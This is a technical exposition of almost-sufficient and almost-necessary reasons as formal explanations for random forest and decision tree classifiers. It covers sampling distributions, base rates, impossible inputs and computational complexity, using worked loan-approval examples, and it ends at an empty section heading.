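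Requiring at least one feature does not solve the problem. The overall probability of a class, its base rate, is a weighted average of the precisions of any feature's values:

P(y) = Σ P(v) × P(y | v), summed over the values v of the feature.

Every feature, even one the forest never uses, has at least one value whose precision is no lower than the base rate, because the base rate is a weighted average of the precisions of the feature's values. If the forest approves 90% of inputs regardless of star sign, "Capricorn" is a 0.9-sufficient reason for approval.

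Potyka and colleagues add a second condition to deal with this. They call a reason almost sufficient only if its precision reaches δ and is also more than 1.1 times the base rate. In other words, the reason has to raise the probability of the class by more than 10% of its original value. They use δ = 0.9. In the loan forest the base rate for approval is 7/16, so {a} exactly doubles it. (It still falls short of 0.9.)

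With these numbers, the second condition matters only for fairly common classes:

| Base rate of the class | Precision required |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | at least 0.90 |
| 0.80 | at least 0.90 |
| 0.85 | above 0.935 |
| 0.90 | above 0.99 |
| 0.95 | impossible, as it would have to exceed 1.045 |

Once the base rate reaches 10/11, or about 0.91, not even an exact reason can pass. That seems too strict, because an exact reason for a common class can still be informative. One alternative is to require that a reason reduce the failure rate, for example by at least half. For a class with a base rate of 0.95, the precision would then have to reach 0.975. An exact reason would always pass, since it never fails, and "Capricorn" would not pass at any base rate below 1. In the loan forest, {a} cuts the failure rate by 78%, from 9/16 to 1/8.

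The base rate depends on the distribution, whichever rule one uses. A fraud detector might flag 1% of real transactions but half of all random combinations of feature values. "Legitimate" would then have a base rate of 0.99 on real transactions and 0.5 on random combinations, so the same reason could pass the test on one distribution and fail it on the other.

### Which inputs count

The distribution can change the precision itself just as much, even when the forest and the reason stay the same. Suppose a bank has 100 applicants with a steady income. Fifty have nothing else, 25 also have a guarantor, and 25 also own property and have a long credit history. The forest refuses the first fifty and approves the others, so the precision of {a} for approval falls from 7/8 to 1/2.

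Other distributions give other numbers for {a}:

| Distribution | Precision of {a} for approval |
|---|---|
| Uniform over inputs | 0.875 |
| Uniform over cells | 0.875 |
| Independent features with the bank's frequencies | 0.578 |
| The bank's applicants | 0.500 |
| Weights that fall with distance from an applicant with only a and b | 0.859 |
| Weights that fall with distance from an applicant with a, b, c and d | 0.984 |

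**Uniform over inputs.** Wäldchen and colleagues make every input equally likely. This needs no data, and two people who analyse the same forest will get the same answer. Wäldchen and colleagues also defend it as a way to expose bad reasoning. Suppose an image classifier is meant to recognise boats but actually recognises water. If the remaining pixels are filled in from realistic images, fixing the pixels of a boat will nearly always bring back the water around it, so the class stays the same and the boat looks like the reason. If they are filled in without regard to the link between boats and water, the class stays the same only when the water is fixed, which shows that the classifier relies on the water.

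Most random inputs look nothing like real ones. If the pixels around a boat are random, the image is mostly noise. Wang and colleagues object that the usual evidence for a model's accuracy doesn't apply to inputs so unlike its training data, and that we may not care how it classifies them. With numerical features, we must also choose the range from which to draw uniform inputs. If a forest approves everyone who earns more than 50,000, the empty reason for approval has precision 0.5 when incomes range from 0 to 100,000, and 0.95 when they range up to a million.

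**Uniform over cells.** Potyka and colleagues avoid choosing a range by dividing each numerical feature into cells, which are ranges of values that no tree in the forest tells apart. They then make all the cells of a feature equally likely. If the trees test age only at 30, 31, 32 and 33, there are five cells:

- up to 30
- over 30 and up to 31
- over 31 and up to 32
- over 32 and up to 33
- over 33

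Each cell has probability 1/5, so the ages from 30 to 33 receive 3/5 of the probability. If ages were spread evenly from 18 to 78, these three years would receive only 1/20. A reason that fails only for this age group would have precision 2/5 if the cells are equally likely and 19/20 if ages are evenly spread.

For yes/no features, cells and values are the same, so the first two rows of the table agree. Potyka and colleagues point out that the two distributions can disagree for continuous features because the cells differ in size. For example, in their forest for predicting diabetes, one cell of a feature that measures family history runs only from 1.180 to 1.181.

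Cells are practical because there are finitely many of them, they are easy to sample, and together they cover every situation the trees can distinguish. Trees also tend to place their thresholds where the classes change, so sampling cells may find exceptions that evenly spread values would rarely hit. But the probabilities depend on how the forest is built as well as on what it outputs. Suppose we add a test for age 31.5 to one of the trees, with the same class on both sides. No output changes, but there are now six cells, and the share of the ages from 30 to 33 rises from 3/5 to 2/3.

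**Independent features.** Another option is to draw each feature independently, using its real frequencies. Bassan, Huang and Katz describe independence as a widespread assumption in explainable AI. It requires little data and simplifies many calculations. In the bank example, a guarantor, property and a long credit history each occur in 25 of the 100 applicants. If each were equally common among applicants without a steady income, and the three were independent, the probability that such an applicant has at least one of them would be 1 − (3/4)³, or about 0.578.

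The real figure could be very different with the same frequencies. The precision of {a} would be 0.25 if the same 25 people had all three, and 0.75 if no one had more than one. Assuming independence gives a number between these extremes, and we can't work out how far off it is from the frequencies alone.

One can also count cases in a dataset, as in the bank example. Bassan, Huang and Katz use such a dataset as a proxy for the true distribution, which is often infeasible to model. Counting keeps all the links between features that occur in the data, and the result is easy to explain. A bank could tell a customer, "Of our last 100 applicants with a steady income, we approved 50."

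Counting works poorly for long reasons because few cases match them. In a dataset of 10,000 people, fixing ten independent yes/no features that are each "yes" half the time leaves about ten people. Even if the true precision is 0.95, there is a 60% chance that all ten have the same class, so the reason will often look perfect. With 20 such features, the only match will usually be the person who asked for the explanation, which makes the precision 1 automatically. Counting also brings back the whole problem of boats and water, since every boat in the data may be on water.

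Wang and colleagues fit a probabilistic model, called a probabilistic circuit, to the data and draw completions from it. The model can generate plausible cases where the dataset has none, and drawing 10,000 completions took about a second. However, this second model may be wrong. Their guarantees assume that it is accurate, and a user who sees "95%" can't easily check that. A model that fits well also reproduces the link between boats and water.

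The choice of which inputs to count can greatly affect a reason's measured precision. Wang and colleagues ran Anchors, a black-box search method that tests random changes near the input, on handwritten 3s and 5s with a precision threshold of 0.95. When they measured the resulting reasons under their own fitted model, the average precision was 0.66. Search errors may account for part of the gap, but the two methods also count different images.

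**Weights that fall with distance.** Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) use distributions centred on the input they want to explain. The weight of another input is proportional to exp(−σ × distance), where the distance is the number of features on which the two differ. For yes/no features, this means changing each free feature independently with probability

q = 1 / (1 + e^σ).

If σ is 0, q is 1/2 and all inputs are equally likely. The last two rows of the table use σ ≈ 1.1, which makes q 1/4. For an applicant with only a steady income and a guarantor, {a} fails when the guarantor disappears and nothing else changes. For an applicant with all four features, {a} fails only if the other three disappear at once, so {a} has higher precision for this applicant.

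Concentrating on nearby inputs also helps with close decisions, such as the 13-to-12 vote in which a seven-feature reason hid how much the other six "yes" features mattered. But it helps only up to a point:

| Chance that each free feature changes | Precision of the seven features |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.952 |
| 0.10 | 0.821 |
| 0.01 | 0.948 |

With a chance of 0.01, most completions are identical to the original input, so almost any reason looks good. The base-rate problem also becomes severe. For the applicant with only a steady income and a guarantor, even the empty reason is 0.96-sufficient at σ = 4. Koriche and colleagues leave σ to the user, who must decide how local the explanation should be. Different values suit different questions, and the forest doesn't determine which value is right.

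It seems best to choose the distribution according to how people will use the number. A customer who hears that the bank approves 95% of applicants like her will take this to mean real applicants, so the bank should use its data or a well-tested model of that data. An auditor who suspects that a model relies on the wrong feature has good reason to break the links between features, though this means testing the model on some strange inputs. A precision computed from uniform cells is fine as a description of the forest, but the bank shouldn't present it as a percentage of people.

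### Impossible inputs

Some combinations of values are impossible. According to *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022), most work on formal explanations assumes that all inputs are possible and equally likely, although this is often false. Leaving out impossible inputs can raise or lower a precision. Suppose that everyone who owns property also has a long credit history. Two of the eight completions of {a} are then impossible, and the forest approves both, so leaving them out lowers the precision from 7/8 to 5/6. Suppose instead that every applicant must have a guarantor or own property. The only completion of {a} that the forest refuses is then impossible, so leaving out the impossible completions raises the precision to 1.

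In general, if a share r of the completions is impossible, then

uniform precision = (1 − r) × precision on possible inputs + r × precision on impossible inputs.

The share r can be very large. Programmers often turn a feature with ten categories into ten yes/no features, exactly one of which should be "yes". Only ten of the 1,024 combinations are possible, so uniform sampling would produce impossible inputs 99% of the time, and the precision would be almost useless as a measure for real cases. The mushroom data that Potyka and colleagues used has yes/no features of this kind, so sampling each of them separately can produce a mushroom with several odours.

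Exact reasons can ignore impossible inputs if we can write down which inputs are possible. *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (2021) replaces the classifier's condition for a decision with "if the input is possible, the classifier makes this decision". Every impossible input satisfies the new condition automatically, so it can't serve as a counterexample. The resulting reasons are sometimes shorter and never longer. If every applicant must have a guarantor or own property, {a} becomes an exact reason for approval. Some of the length that makes exact reasons unwieldy therefore comes from covering cases that can't occur, and we can remove it without losing certainty. *On Logic-Based Explainability with Partially Specified Inputs* (2023) instead gives impossible inputs a "don't care" class.

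Counting impossible inputs as successes does not work for relaxed reasons, because it inflates their precision. With the ten categories above, 1,014 of the 1,024 combinations are impossible and would count as successes for any class, so even the empty reason would be 0.99-sufficient for every class. Precision has to be the share of possible completions that keep the class. This requires counting or sampling only possible completions, which can be much harder than setting each free feature by a coin flip.

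## Almost-necessary reasons

The precision of a reason is the share of matching inputs that receive the class. Necessity turns this around: it is the share of the class's inputs that match the reason. A partial assignment n is a δ-necessary reason for a class y, or an almost-necessary one, when

P(x agrees with n | F(x) = y) ≥ δ,

where x is a random input that follows D. The probability on the left is the necessity of n for y. If all inputs are equally likely, it is again a ratio of two counts:

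necessity of n = (inputs in class y that agree with n) / (all inputs in class y).

In the loan forest, refusal has no exact necessary reason except the empty one. But eight of the nine refused applicants have no steady income, so "not a" is 8/9-necessary for refusal. The next most common values, "not b", "not c" and "not d", each hold for only five of the nine.

Watson, Gultchin and colleagues defined this measure for classifiers in general in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021). Potyka and colleagues introduced δ-necessary reasons for random forests in their technical report, which later appeared in shorter form as *Explaining Random Forests Using Bipolar Argumentation and Markov Networks* (2023). Watson and colleagues compare sufficiency to precision and necessity to recall, two standard scores for a predictor. Suppose someone predicts a refusal for each of the eight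 applicants without a steady income. All eight predictions are right, so the precision is 1. They cover eight of the nine refusals, so the recall is 8/9.

Every input in a class satisfies an exact necessary reason for that class. Calautti and colleagues therefore consider a necessary reason more informative the fewer inputs outside the class satisfy it. For example, "a steady income" holds for all seven approved applicants and only one refused applicant. An almost-necessary reason may also fail to hold for some inputs in the class, as "not a" does for one applicant in the refused class.

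### Contraposition changes the degree

For exact reasons, "a is sufficient for approval" and "not a is necessary for refusal" are the same statement. With degrees they are not:

| Statement | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| a is sufficient for approval | approve, given a | 7/8 |
| not a is necessary for refusal | not a, given refuse | 8/9 |
| a is necessary for approval | a, given approve | 1 |
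| not a is sufficient for refusal | refuse, given not a | 1 |

The values 7/8 and 8/9 come from the same exception, the applicant who has a steady income and nothing else. This applicant is one of eight with a steady income, but one of nine whom the forest refuses. In general, for a value v and a two-class forest without ties,

1 − necessity of "not v" for the other class = (1 − precision of v for y) × P(v) / P(not y).

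So the degrees agree only if there are no exceptions or if v is exactly as common as the other class. They can differ greatly. Suppose a fraud detector flags 60 of 9,000 domestic payments and 40 of 1,000 foreign ones. "Domestic" is then 0.993-sufficient for "legitimate", but "foreign" is only 0.4-necessary for a flag, since 40 of the 100 flagged payments are foreign.

Watson and colleagues note that there is no probabilistic law of contraposition. "If y, then x" and "if not x, then not y" are logically equivalent, but their probabilistic versions, P(x | y) and P(not y | not x), are different measures. The definition of δ-necessity uses P(x | y).

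Someone who wants to avoid a class can always do so by violating an exact necessary reason. Violating a relaxed one succeeds with probability P(not y | not x), which can be low even when the necessity is high. Suppose a bank refuses 450 of the 940 applicants without a guarantor and 50 of the 60 with one. "No guarantor" is 0.9-necessary for refusal, since 450 of the 500 refused applicants have none, but the bank still refuses 83% of the applicants who have one.

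### Merging necessary reasons

Exact necessary reasons combine without any loss: values that are each necessary on their own are also necessary together.

With almost-necessary reasons, each value may be missing from a share 1 − δ of the class, and different values may be missing from different inputs. In the worst case the missing shares add up. If m values are each δ-necessary, all we know about the merged set is that

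necessity of the merged set ≥ 1 − m(1 − δ).

For δ = 0.9, the merged set could have any of these values, depending on how the exceptions overlap:

| Values merged | No overlap | Independent exceptions | Same exceptions every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.90 |

The worst case can occur, for example in a classifier with ten yes/no features that accepts an input when exactly nine are "yes". It accepts ten inputs, and each feature is "yes" in nine of them, so each "yes" is 0.9-necessary for acceptance. Merging all ten gives the input with ten yeses, which the classifier rejects, so the merged "necessary reason" for acceptance is an exact sufficient reason for rejection. In the loan forest, "not a" is 8/9-necessary for refusal and "not b" is 5/9-necessary, but the pair is only 4/9-necessary, which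 is also the lower limit.

Almost-necessary reasons cannot always be combined into a single larger one, although Potyka and colleagues write that they can. They base this on a similar result they prove about exact reasons, that every value in a necessary set is itself necessary. That result extends to degrees of necessity, because each value appears in at least as many inputs as the whole set does. But combining reasons requires the converse, that if several values are each necessary, the set of them is too, and this can fail once exceptions are allowed.

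An easy fix is to count how many inputs of the class contain all the merged values at once, and report that number. Another is to report the values separately, as in "90% of approved applicants have a steady income, and 90% own property." This statement is correct, but it does not imply that 90% of approved applicants have both.

Relaxation also means there may no longer be a single largest necessary reason. In the nine-of-ten example with δ = 0.8, any two yeses together are 0.8-necessary but no three are, so 45 pairs tie for largest. Data miners face the same problem when they look for sets of items that often occur together, and Potyka and colleagues plan to try rule-mining algorithms in place of their brute-force search.

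### Rare values and common values

A rare value cannot be necessary for a common class. The inputs that have the value and the class cannot outnumber the inputs that have the value, so

P(v | y) = P(v and y) / P(y) ≤ P(v) / P(y).

This ceiling is low for numerical features, because a forest with many thresholds divides them into many cells. If the cells are equally likely, the highest possible necessity of a single cell is:

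| Cells of the feature | Class with probability 1/2 | Class with probability 1/10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

A range must cover at least nine of 20 cells to be 0.9-necessary for a class with probability 1/2. Suppose a forest approves only people who earn more than 30,000, and its thresholds divide the incomes above that into 15 cells. "More than 30,000" is an exact necessary reason, but each cell may contain only a fifteenth of the approved applicants. Potyka and colleagues test one cell at a time, so their method would miss this reason unless someone joined the cells first.

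Sufficient reasons do not have this problem, and a narrow cell can easily have precision 1. What limits them is a reason that is too common for its class, since P(y | v) is at most P(y) / P(v). The two measures are in a fixed ratio:

necessity / precision = P(v) / P(y).

A reason that is both 0.9-sufficient and 0.9-necessary must therefore have between 0.9 and 1.11 times the probability of the class. In the loan forest, "not a" does well on both measures because its probability, 8/16, is close to that of refusal, 9/16.

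Wide ranges create another form of the base-rate problem. In the guarantor example, "no guarantor" is 0.9-necessary for refusal mainly because 94% of all applicants have no guarantor. Having no guarantor is slightly less common among refused applicants than among all applicants. The same problem arises when someone uses necessary reasons to look for bias. If 95% of a bank's approved applicants are men, "male" is 0.95-necessary for a loan, but this is not evidence of bias in the model if 95% of all applicants are men.

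So a useful almost-necessary reason should be clearly more common in the class than elsewhere. The rule that Potyka and colleagues apply to sufficient reasons, an increase of more than 10%, would work here without any change, because

P(v | y) / P(v) = P(y | v) / P(y).

They leave it out for necessary reasons, on the grounds that uniform sampling from the cells gives every value a prior probability of at most 0.5. This holds for single cells, apart from small shifts caused by leaving out ties. A cell with probability 0.5 and necessity 0.9 is 1.8 times as common in the class as overall, and an input outside the cell is at most a fifth as likely as the average input to be in the class. The argument fails for cells joined into ranges and for real data.

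### Whether relaxing produces necessary reasons

Relaxation was supposed to help with necessary reasons because exact ones often don't exist. It does help with refusal in the loan forest, and Potyka and colleagues found that the absence of a foul smell was 0.98-necessary for "edible" in their mushroom forest. Such cases depend on a single feature value without which the forest assigns hardly any input to the class.

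In the vote of 25 trees, no feature has that much power. If one feature is "yes", the forest outputs "yes" when at least 12 of the other 24 are "yes". The probability of exactly 12 is 0.161, so by symmetry the probability of at least 12 is

0.5 + 0.161/2 ≈ 0.58.

A "yes" from the feature and a "yes" from the forest both have probability 1/2, so the feature's necessity is also 0.58. It falls to 0.54 with 101 trees and to 0.51 with 1,001. In the original forest, relaxing the threshold to 0.95 cuts a sufficient reason from 13 features to seven, but the only necessary reason at any reasonable threshold is the empty one. Those seven features have a precision of 0.952 but a necessity of only 0.015, because very few "yes" inputs contain all seven.

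Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, give an example of a classifier that suggests where to take a friend. It uses two features, the temperature and the friend's favourite activity, each with three values. It suggests the beach whenever the day is hot, and the mountains if the day is mild and the friend likes climbing or if it is freezing and the friend likes skiing. Otherwise it suggests the cinema. "Hot" is an exact necessary reason for the beach, but the mountains and the cinema have none. Relaxing the definition helps little with these two classes, because no value has a necessity above 1/2 for either when the nine inputs are equally likely. Amgoud and Cooper prove that no method can always return an explanation, never return an empty one, and use only values that the whole class shares, and allowing a few exceptions does not remove this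 difficulty.

Another option is to combine reasons with "or". Watson and colleagues measure the necessity of a list of reasons as the share of the class that matches at least one of them. In the loan forest, {a, b} has a necessity of 4/7 for approval. Adding {a, c} to the list raises this to 6/7, and then adding {a, d} raises it to 1. Their method lists the minimal reasons whose precision reaches a threshold and reports their joint necessity. A higher threshold leaves fewer reasons on the list, so they suggest using the joint necessity to choose the threshold. They expect sufficiency to be the main interest in most applications.

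Joining almost-sufficient reasons with "or" works well if the list is short. In the vote of 25 trees, each of the 480,700 ways to choose seven features gives a reason, and together these reasons cover every "yes" input but also nearly every "no" input. At least seven of the 25 features are "yes" in over 99% of all inputs, so the precision of "at least one of these reasons holds" is only 0.504, although each reason has a precision of 0.952. Joining exact sufficient reasons with "or" always gives another sufficient condition, but joining almost-sufficient ones can give a condition that is nearly uninformative, as can joining almost-necessary reasons with "and".

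### Necessity for one decision

Several other measures use the word "necessary", or a similar term, for a single decision. They can disagree with class-level necessity. For example, the approval of the loan applicant who has only a steady income and a guarantor depends on both, but only the steady income is necessary for approval in general.

Amgoud and Cooper handle such cases with a local version of exact necessity. A set of an input's values is necessary for its decision if changing all of them to any other values, while keeping the rest fixed, always changes the class. On a mild day with a friend who likes climbing, both "mild" and "climbing" pass this test, although neither is necessary for the mountains as a class. The test is stricter than the one for a contrastive reason, which requires only one choice of new values that changes the class. Some decisions have no local necessary reason.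 For example, no set of values passes the test on a freezing day with a friend who likes reading.

In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan and colleagues instead relax contrastive reasons. A set of features S is δ-contrastive for an input if redrawing the features in S, with all others fixed, changes the class with probability at least δ. For the applicant above, redrawing a yields "no steady income" half the time, so the decision flips with probability 1/2. Redrawing b also flips it with probability 1/2. Both features are therefore 1/2-contrastive, although a is 1-necessary for approval and b is only 4/7-necessary.

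The probability that redrawing S changes the class is one minus the precision of the features outside S. Redrawing a and b flips the decision with probability 3/4, because {not c, not d} has a precision of 1/4 for approval. Redrawing c as well lowers the probability to 5/8, since the applicant might gain c. So adding features to S can make it a less contrastive reason.

Bassan and colleagues write that setting δ to 1 recovers the exact definitions. This is true for sufficient reasons but not for contrastive reasons of a single input. An exact contrastive reason needs only one change of values that alters the decision, so any probability above zero is enough. The probability cannot reach 1 if a redraw can return the original values. For this applicant, no set of features has a probability above 3/4, so none would meet a threshold of 0.9.

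Averaging the probability over all inputs gives a global measure. This measure separates the two features clearly, since redrawing a flips 7/16 of decisions on average and redrawing b flips only 1/16. The global measure never falls when S grows, so it is largest when all features are redrawn. With two classes, that maximum is the chance that two independent inputs get different classes, which is at most 1/2. A threshold of 0.9, carried over from sufficient reasons, therefore yields no global contrastive reasons for a two-class forest.

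The philosopher and computer scientist Judea Pearl defines necessity for causes. His probability of necessity is the chance that y would not have happened without x, given that both x and y did happen. To apply it to the loan forest, assume that changing one feature leaves the others alone. Four approved applicants have a guarantor, and only one of them would get a refusal without it, so the probability of necessity for b is 1/4. For a it is 1. These are the results for the applicant's two values:

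| Measure | Steady income (a) | Guarantor (b) |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity for approval as a class | 1 | 4/7 |
| Chance that redrawing it flips this applicant's decision | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Pearl's probability of necessity | 1 | 1/4 |

Watson and colleagues show that, in their framework, Pearl's necessity measures how sufficient the absence of x is for the opposite outcome, and that Pearl has no counterpart to P(x | y). They also disagree with Galhotra and others, who called non-causal uses of necessity and sufficiency "incorrect and misleading". Causal and non-causal measures suit different questions. An auditor who wants to know what approved applicants have in common needs P(x | y), while an applicant who wants to know whether the guarantor made the difference needs a counterfactual.

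### Asking for both at once

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Attribution with Necessity and Sufficiency via Dual-stage Perturbation Test*, turn Pearl's probabilities into one importance score. Their "cause" is a disturbance of some features, and their "effect" is a change in the model's output. The score is

PN × P(cause and effect both occur) + PS × P(neither occurs),

where PN and PS are Pearl's probabilities of necessity and sufficiency. They choose the size of the neighbourhood around the input, and the change in output that counts as an effect, so as to make the score as high as possible. Suppose a model outputs 1 when x₁ − x₂ > 1, and ignores x₃. At the input (1, 1, 1), replacing any of the values with 0 leaves the output at 0, so ordinary methods may give x₁ and x₃ the same score of zero. The new score is zero for x₃ but can be positive for x₁, because it also takes nearby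 inputs into account. However, this "necessity" belongs to the disturbance, so one cannot read the score as the share of a class that has some value.

*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) works with average outputs. A set of features is ε-sufficient for an input if fixing it brings the average output within ε of the original output. It is ε-necessary if redrawing it, with the rest fixed, brings the average output within ε of the baseline, which is the average when nothing is fixed. A smaller ε is better in both cases. One then looks for a small set that minimises

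α × (distance from the original output) + (1 − α) × (distance from the baseline),

with a weight α between 0 and 1.

For the approved applicant in the loan forest, the baseline is 7/16 when approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0. Redrawing either a or b alone brings the average to 1/2, so each is 1/16-necessary. Fixing a gives an average of 7/8, while fixing b gives only 1/2, so a is closer to sufficient and ranks above b on the combined measure for any positive α. Redrawing both lowers the average to 1/4, which is further from the baseline. The pair therefore counts as less necessary than either feature alone, even though redrawing it is more likely to reverse the decision.

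A sufficient set and a necessary set must share a feature if ε is less than half the distance between the original output and the baseline, and if the sufficient set stays ε-sufficient whenever features are added to it. If the two sets shared no feature, the features outside the necessary set would include the whole sufficient set. Fixing those outside features would then put the average output within ε of both the original output and the baseline, which is impossible because the two are more than 2ε apart. This result is a graded analogue of the rule that every contrastive reason shares a feature with every sufficient reason.

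*Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) looks for complete sets of pixels, which are both sufficient and necessary. A set is sufficient if the classifier still gives the original class when everything else is masked, and necessary if masking the set alone changes the class. In this paper, δ is instead the fraction of the model's original confidence that the explanation has to reach. In one photograph of a washbasin, the original confidence was 0.6. A small sufficient set kept the class with a confidence of only 0.04, and a complete set reached 0.757. Masking the complete set changed the class to toilet seat.

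With their own pixel ranking, sufficient sets covered about 4% of an image on average, and complete sets that also matched the original confidence covered about 53%. Some of that increase comes from matching the confidence rather than from necessity. The 4% is also less impressive than it looks, because this kind of sufficiency considers only one completion, in which every other pixel is masked. In a photograph of a ladybug, restoring a few more of the original pixels to a sufficient set changed the classification to newt.

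## Why short almost-sufficient reasons are hard to find

An exact sufficient reason stays sufficient when we add values to it, so a search can remove values one at a time and stop when none can go. Relaxed reasons do not behave this way. Take an applicant with a steady income and a long credit history but no guarantor and no property, whom the loan forest approves. Fixing this applicant's values one after another gives:

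| Values fixed | Completions | Refused completions | Precision for approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 16 | 9 | 7/16 |
| a | 8 | 1 | 7/8 |
| a, not b | 4 | 1 | 3/4 |
| a, not b, not c | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| a, not b, not c, d | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Every added value is true of the applicant, yet the precision falls from 7/8 to 1/2 before it reaches 1. It falls because each added value halves the number of completions but leaves the same exception, an applicant with a steady income and nothing else.

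Adding a feature can lower the precision of any reason whose precision is below 1. The precision of {a} is the average of the precisions of {a, b} and {a, not b}, which are 1 and 3/4. If one value of a feature raises the precision, another value must lower it, and the applicant may have the value that lowers it. This can't happen to an exact reason, because its average is 1 and so every value must also give a precision of 1. Precision is therefore not monotone, since a monotone measure never falls when a feature is added. A bank that adds "no guarantor" to make its explanation more complete would make it less reliable.

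### Three kinds of minimal reason

Without monotonicity, a reason can be minimal in three different senses, which Izza and colleagues define separately:

- A **smallest** reason has as few features as any δ-sufficient reason for the input.
- A **subset-minimal** reason contains no smaller δ-sufficient reason.
- A **locally minimal** reason stops being δ-sufficient if we remove any single feature.

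Every smallest reason is subset-minimal, and every subset-minimal reason is locally minimal, but neither converse holds. In the earlier loan forest example, {not a} and {not b, not c, not d} are both subset-minimal exact reasons for refusal, but only {not a} is a smallest one.

For exact reasons, subset-minimal and locally minimal mean the same thing. To see how they come apart, consider a classifier with two features that have ten equally likely values each. It keeps the input's class if both features match the input or if neither does. The precisions are:

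- With nothing fixed, both features match with probability 0.01 and neither matches with probability 0.81, so the precision is 0.82.
- With one feature fixed, the class survives only if the other feature happens to match, so the precision is 0.1.
- With both fixed, the precision is 1.

Suppose δ = 0.8 and a search starts with both features and removes one at a time. Removing either one lowers the precision to 0.1, so the search stops at two features, although the empty set qualifies. A single decision tree with four leaves can compute this classifier. The same problem can occur with yes/no features. If the class changes only when exactly one of three yes/no features differs from the input, the empty set has precision 5/8, any one or two features have precision 1/2, and all three have precision 1. At δ = 0.6, a search that starts with all three features cannot remove any of them, although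 the empty set again qualifies.

Even a locally minimal reason takes more work to find than an exact one. Izza and colleagues' basic algorithm goes through the features once and drops each one if the rest still reach δ. Suppose it runs at δ = 0.8 on the approved applicant above, starting with the credit history (d). Without d, the precision is 1/2, so d stays. The income (a) stays too, and then "not b" and "not c" are dropped, which leaves {a, d}. But d can now be dropped, because {a} has a precision of 7/8. A single pass is enough for exact reasons, but here the algorithm has to repeat the pass until nothing more is removed. That still takes at most about m² checks for m features.

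Confirming that a reason is subset-minimal can take far longer than confirming that it is locally minimal, meaning that no single feature can be dropped. For a reason with 20 features, checking local minimality means testing the 20 subsets that lack one feature, but checking subset-minimality may mean testing more than a million proper subsets. Izza and colleagues settle for locally minimal reasons, which in their experiments were usually subset-minimal too.

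### Searching and counting together

Finding a smallest almost-sufficient reason is hard because there are many sets of features to search and many cases to count for each set. There are about 16 billion ways to choose seven features from 100. If the features are yes/no, checking just one choice by brute force means going through all 2⁹³ ways to fill in the other 93.

Complexity theory has a class for this combination. A typical question in the class PP is whether more than half of all assignments make a formula true. NP^PP contains questions that ask whether some object exists, where checking a proposed object means answering a PP question. Here the object is a small set of features, and the PP question is whether enough completions keep the class. Wäldchen and colleagues proved that, for a classifier written as a logical circuit, deciding whether an input has a δ-sufficient reason of at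 most a given size is NP^PP-complete. The result holds for every δ from 1/2 up to, but not including, 1. (At δ = 1, one counterexample is enough to reject a set, so no counting is necessary.)

Their proof starts from a standard NP^PP-complete problem called E-MAJ-SAT, which asks whether we can set the first k variables of a formula so that most settings of the other variables make it true. In E-MAJ-SAT the variables are given and we choose their values, whereas in a reason we choose the features and their values come from the input. To handle this difference, Wäldchen and colleagues give each of the k variables a copy. In the input they explain, every original is 0 and every copy is 1, so fixing the original amounts to choosing 0 and fixing the copy amounts to choosing 1. Whenever an original and its copy differ, a random bit decides the output, so these cases split evenly and don't change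 which output has the majority. Further steps raise the threshold from one half to δ and ensure that fixing other features doesn't help.

Bassan and colleagues note in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that the problem is also this hard for tree ensembles, which is unsurprising because a modest number of trees can represent a logical formula. Replacing the set of features with a short list of weights does not make the problem easier. Koriche and colleagues studied explanations that cover every input with the same weighted total as the original input, and proved that finding the best one is also NP^PP-hard when the model is a neural network.

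Searching for a short almost-sufficient reason is still hard when the count only has to be approximate. Wäldchen and colleagues first relax the problem in this way. An algorithm must answer "yes" if some set of k features reaches δ and "no" if every such set falls below δ − ε, but may give either answer in between. Random sampling can then replace exact counting, which removes much of the difficulty of checking a set.

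They then also allow the reason to be longer than the smallest one. Even with the tolerance on the probability, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a reason within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest size, where d is the number of features, for any α > 0, unless P = NP. For d = 1,000 and α = 0.1, the factor is about 500. The entire input is at most d times as long as the smallest reason whenever that reason is not empty, so for large d no fast algorithm can guarantee a much better factor than returning the entire input does. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) extended these results to neural networks with continuous inputs.

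### One tree is already hard

Counting is easy in a single tree. For each leaf, Izza and colleagues multiply together the numbers of values that the free features can take along the path to it. A leaf counts as zero if a fixed value rules out its path. The precision is the total for the leaves that give the right class, divided by the total for all leaves. Short relaxed reasons are still hard to find for one tree, because counting is not the only obstacle.

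They are not. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) established that the search is hard on its own, even when all inputs are equally likely:

| Task for one tree | Exact reasons | Relaxed reasons (δ < 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Check a set of features | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Find a locally minimal reason | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Find a subset-minimal reason | polynomial time | NP-hard |
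| Find a smallest reason | NP-hard | NP-hard, and hard to approximate |

The third row shows the effect of losing monotonicity. Checking the precision after each removal is easy, but a search that removes one feature at a time may get stuck, as in the example with ten values.

The final entry in the table comes from *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* (Kozachinskiy, 2023), which proves that it is hard to distinguish trees that have a very short reason with very high precision from trees where even a moderately precise reason needs almost all the features. As Subercaseaux and colleagues restate the result, a fast algorithm may return reasons that are nearly d times too long, even if it is allowed to raise or lower δ by ε. This assumes that no algorithm can solve SAT in quasi-polynomial time, which is only slightly longer than polynomial time.

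Izza and colleagues use a constraint solver to find smallest relaxed reasons for one tree. They write the leaf counts as arithmetic constraints, with a yes/no variable for whether each feature is free, and use the solver to free as many features as possible. The number of solver calls grows only logarithmically with the number of features, although each call may take a long time. The encoding relies on leaf counts that are easy to compute for one tree, so it does not carry over directly to a forest.

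### Forests and finite datasets

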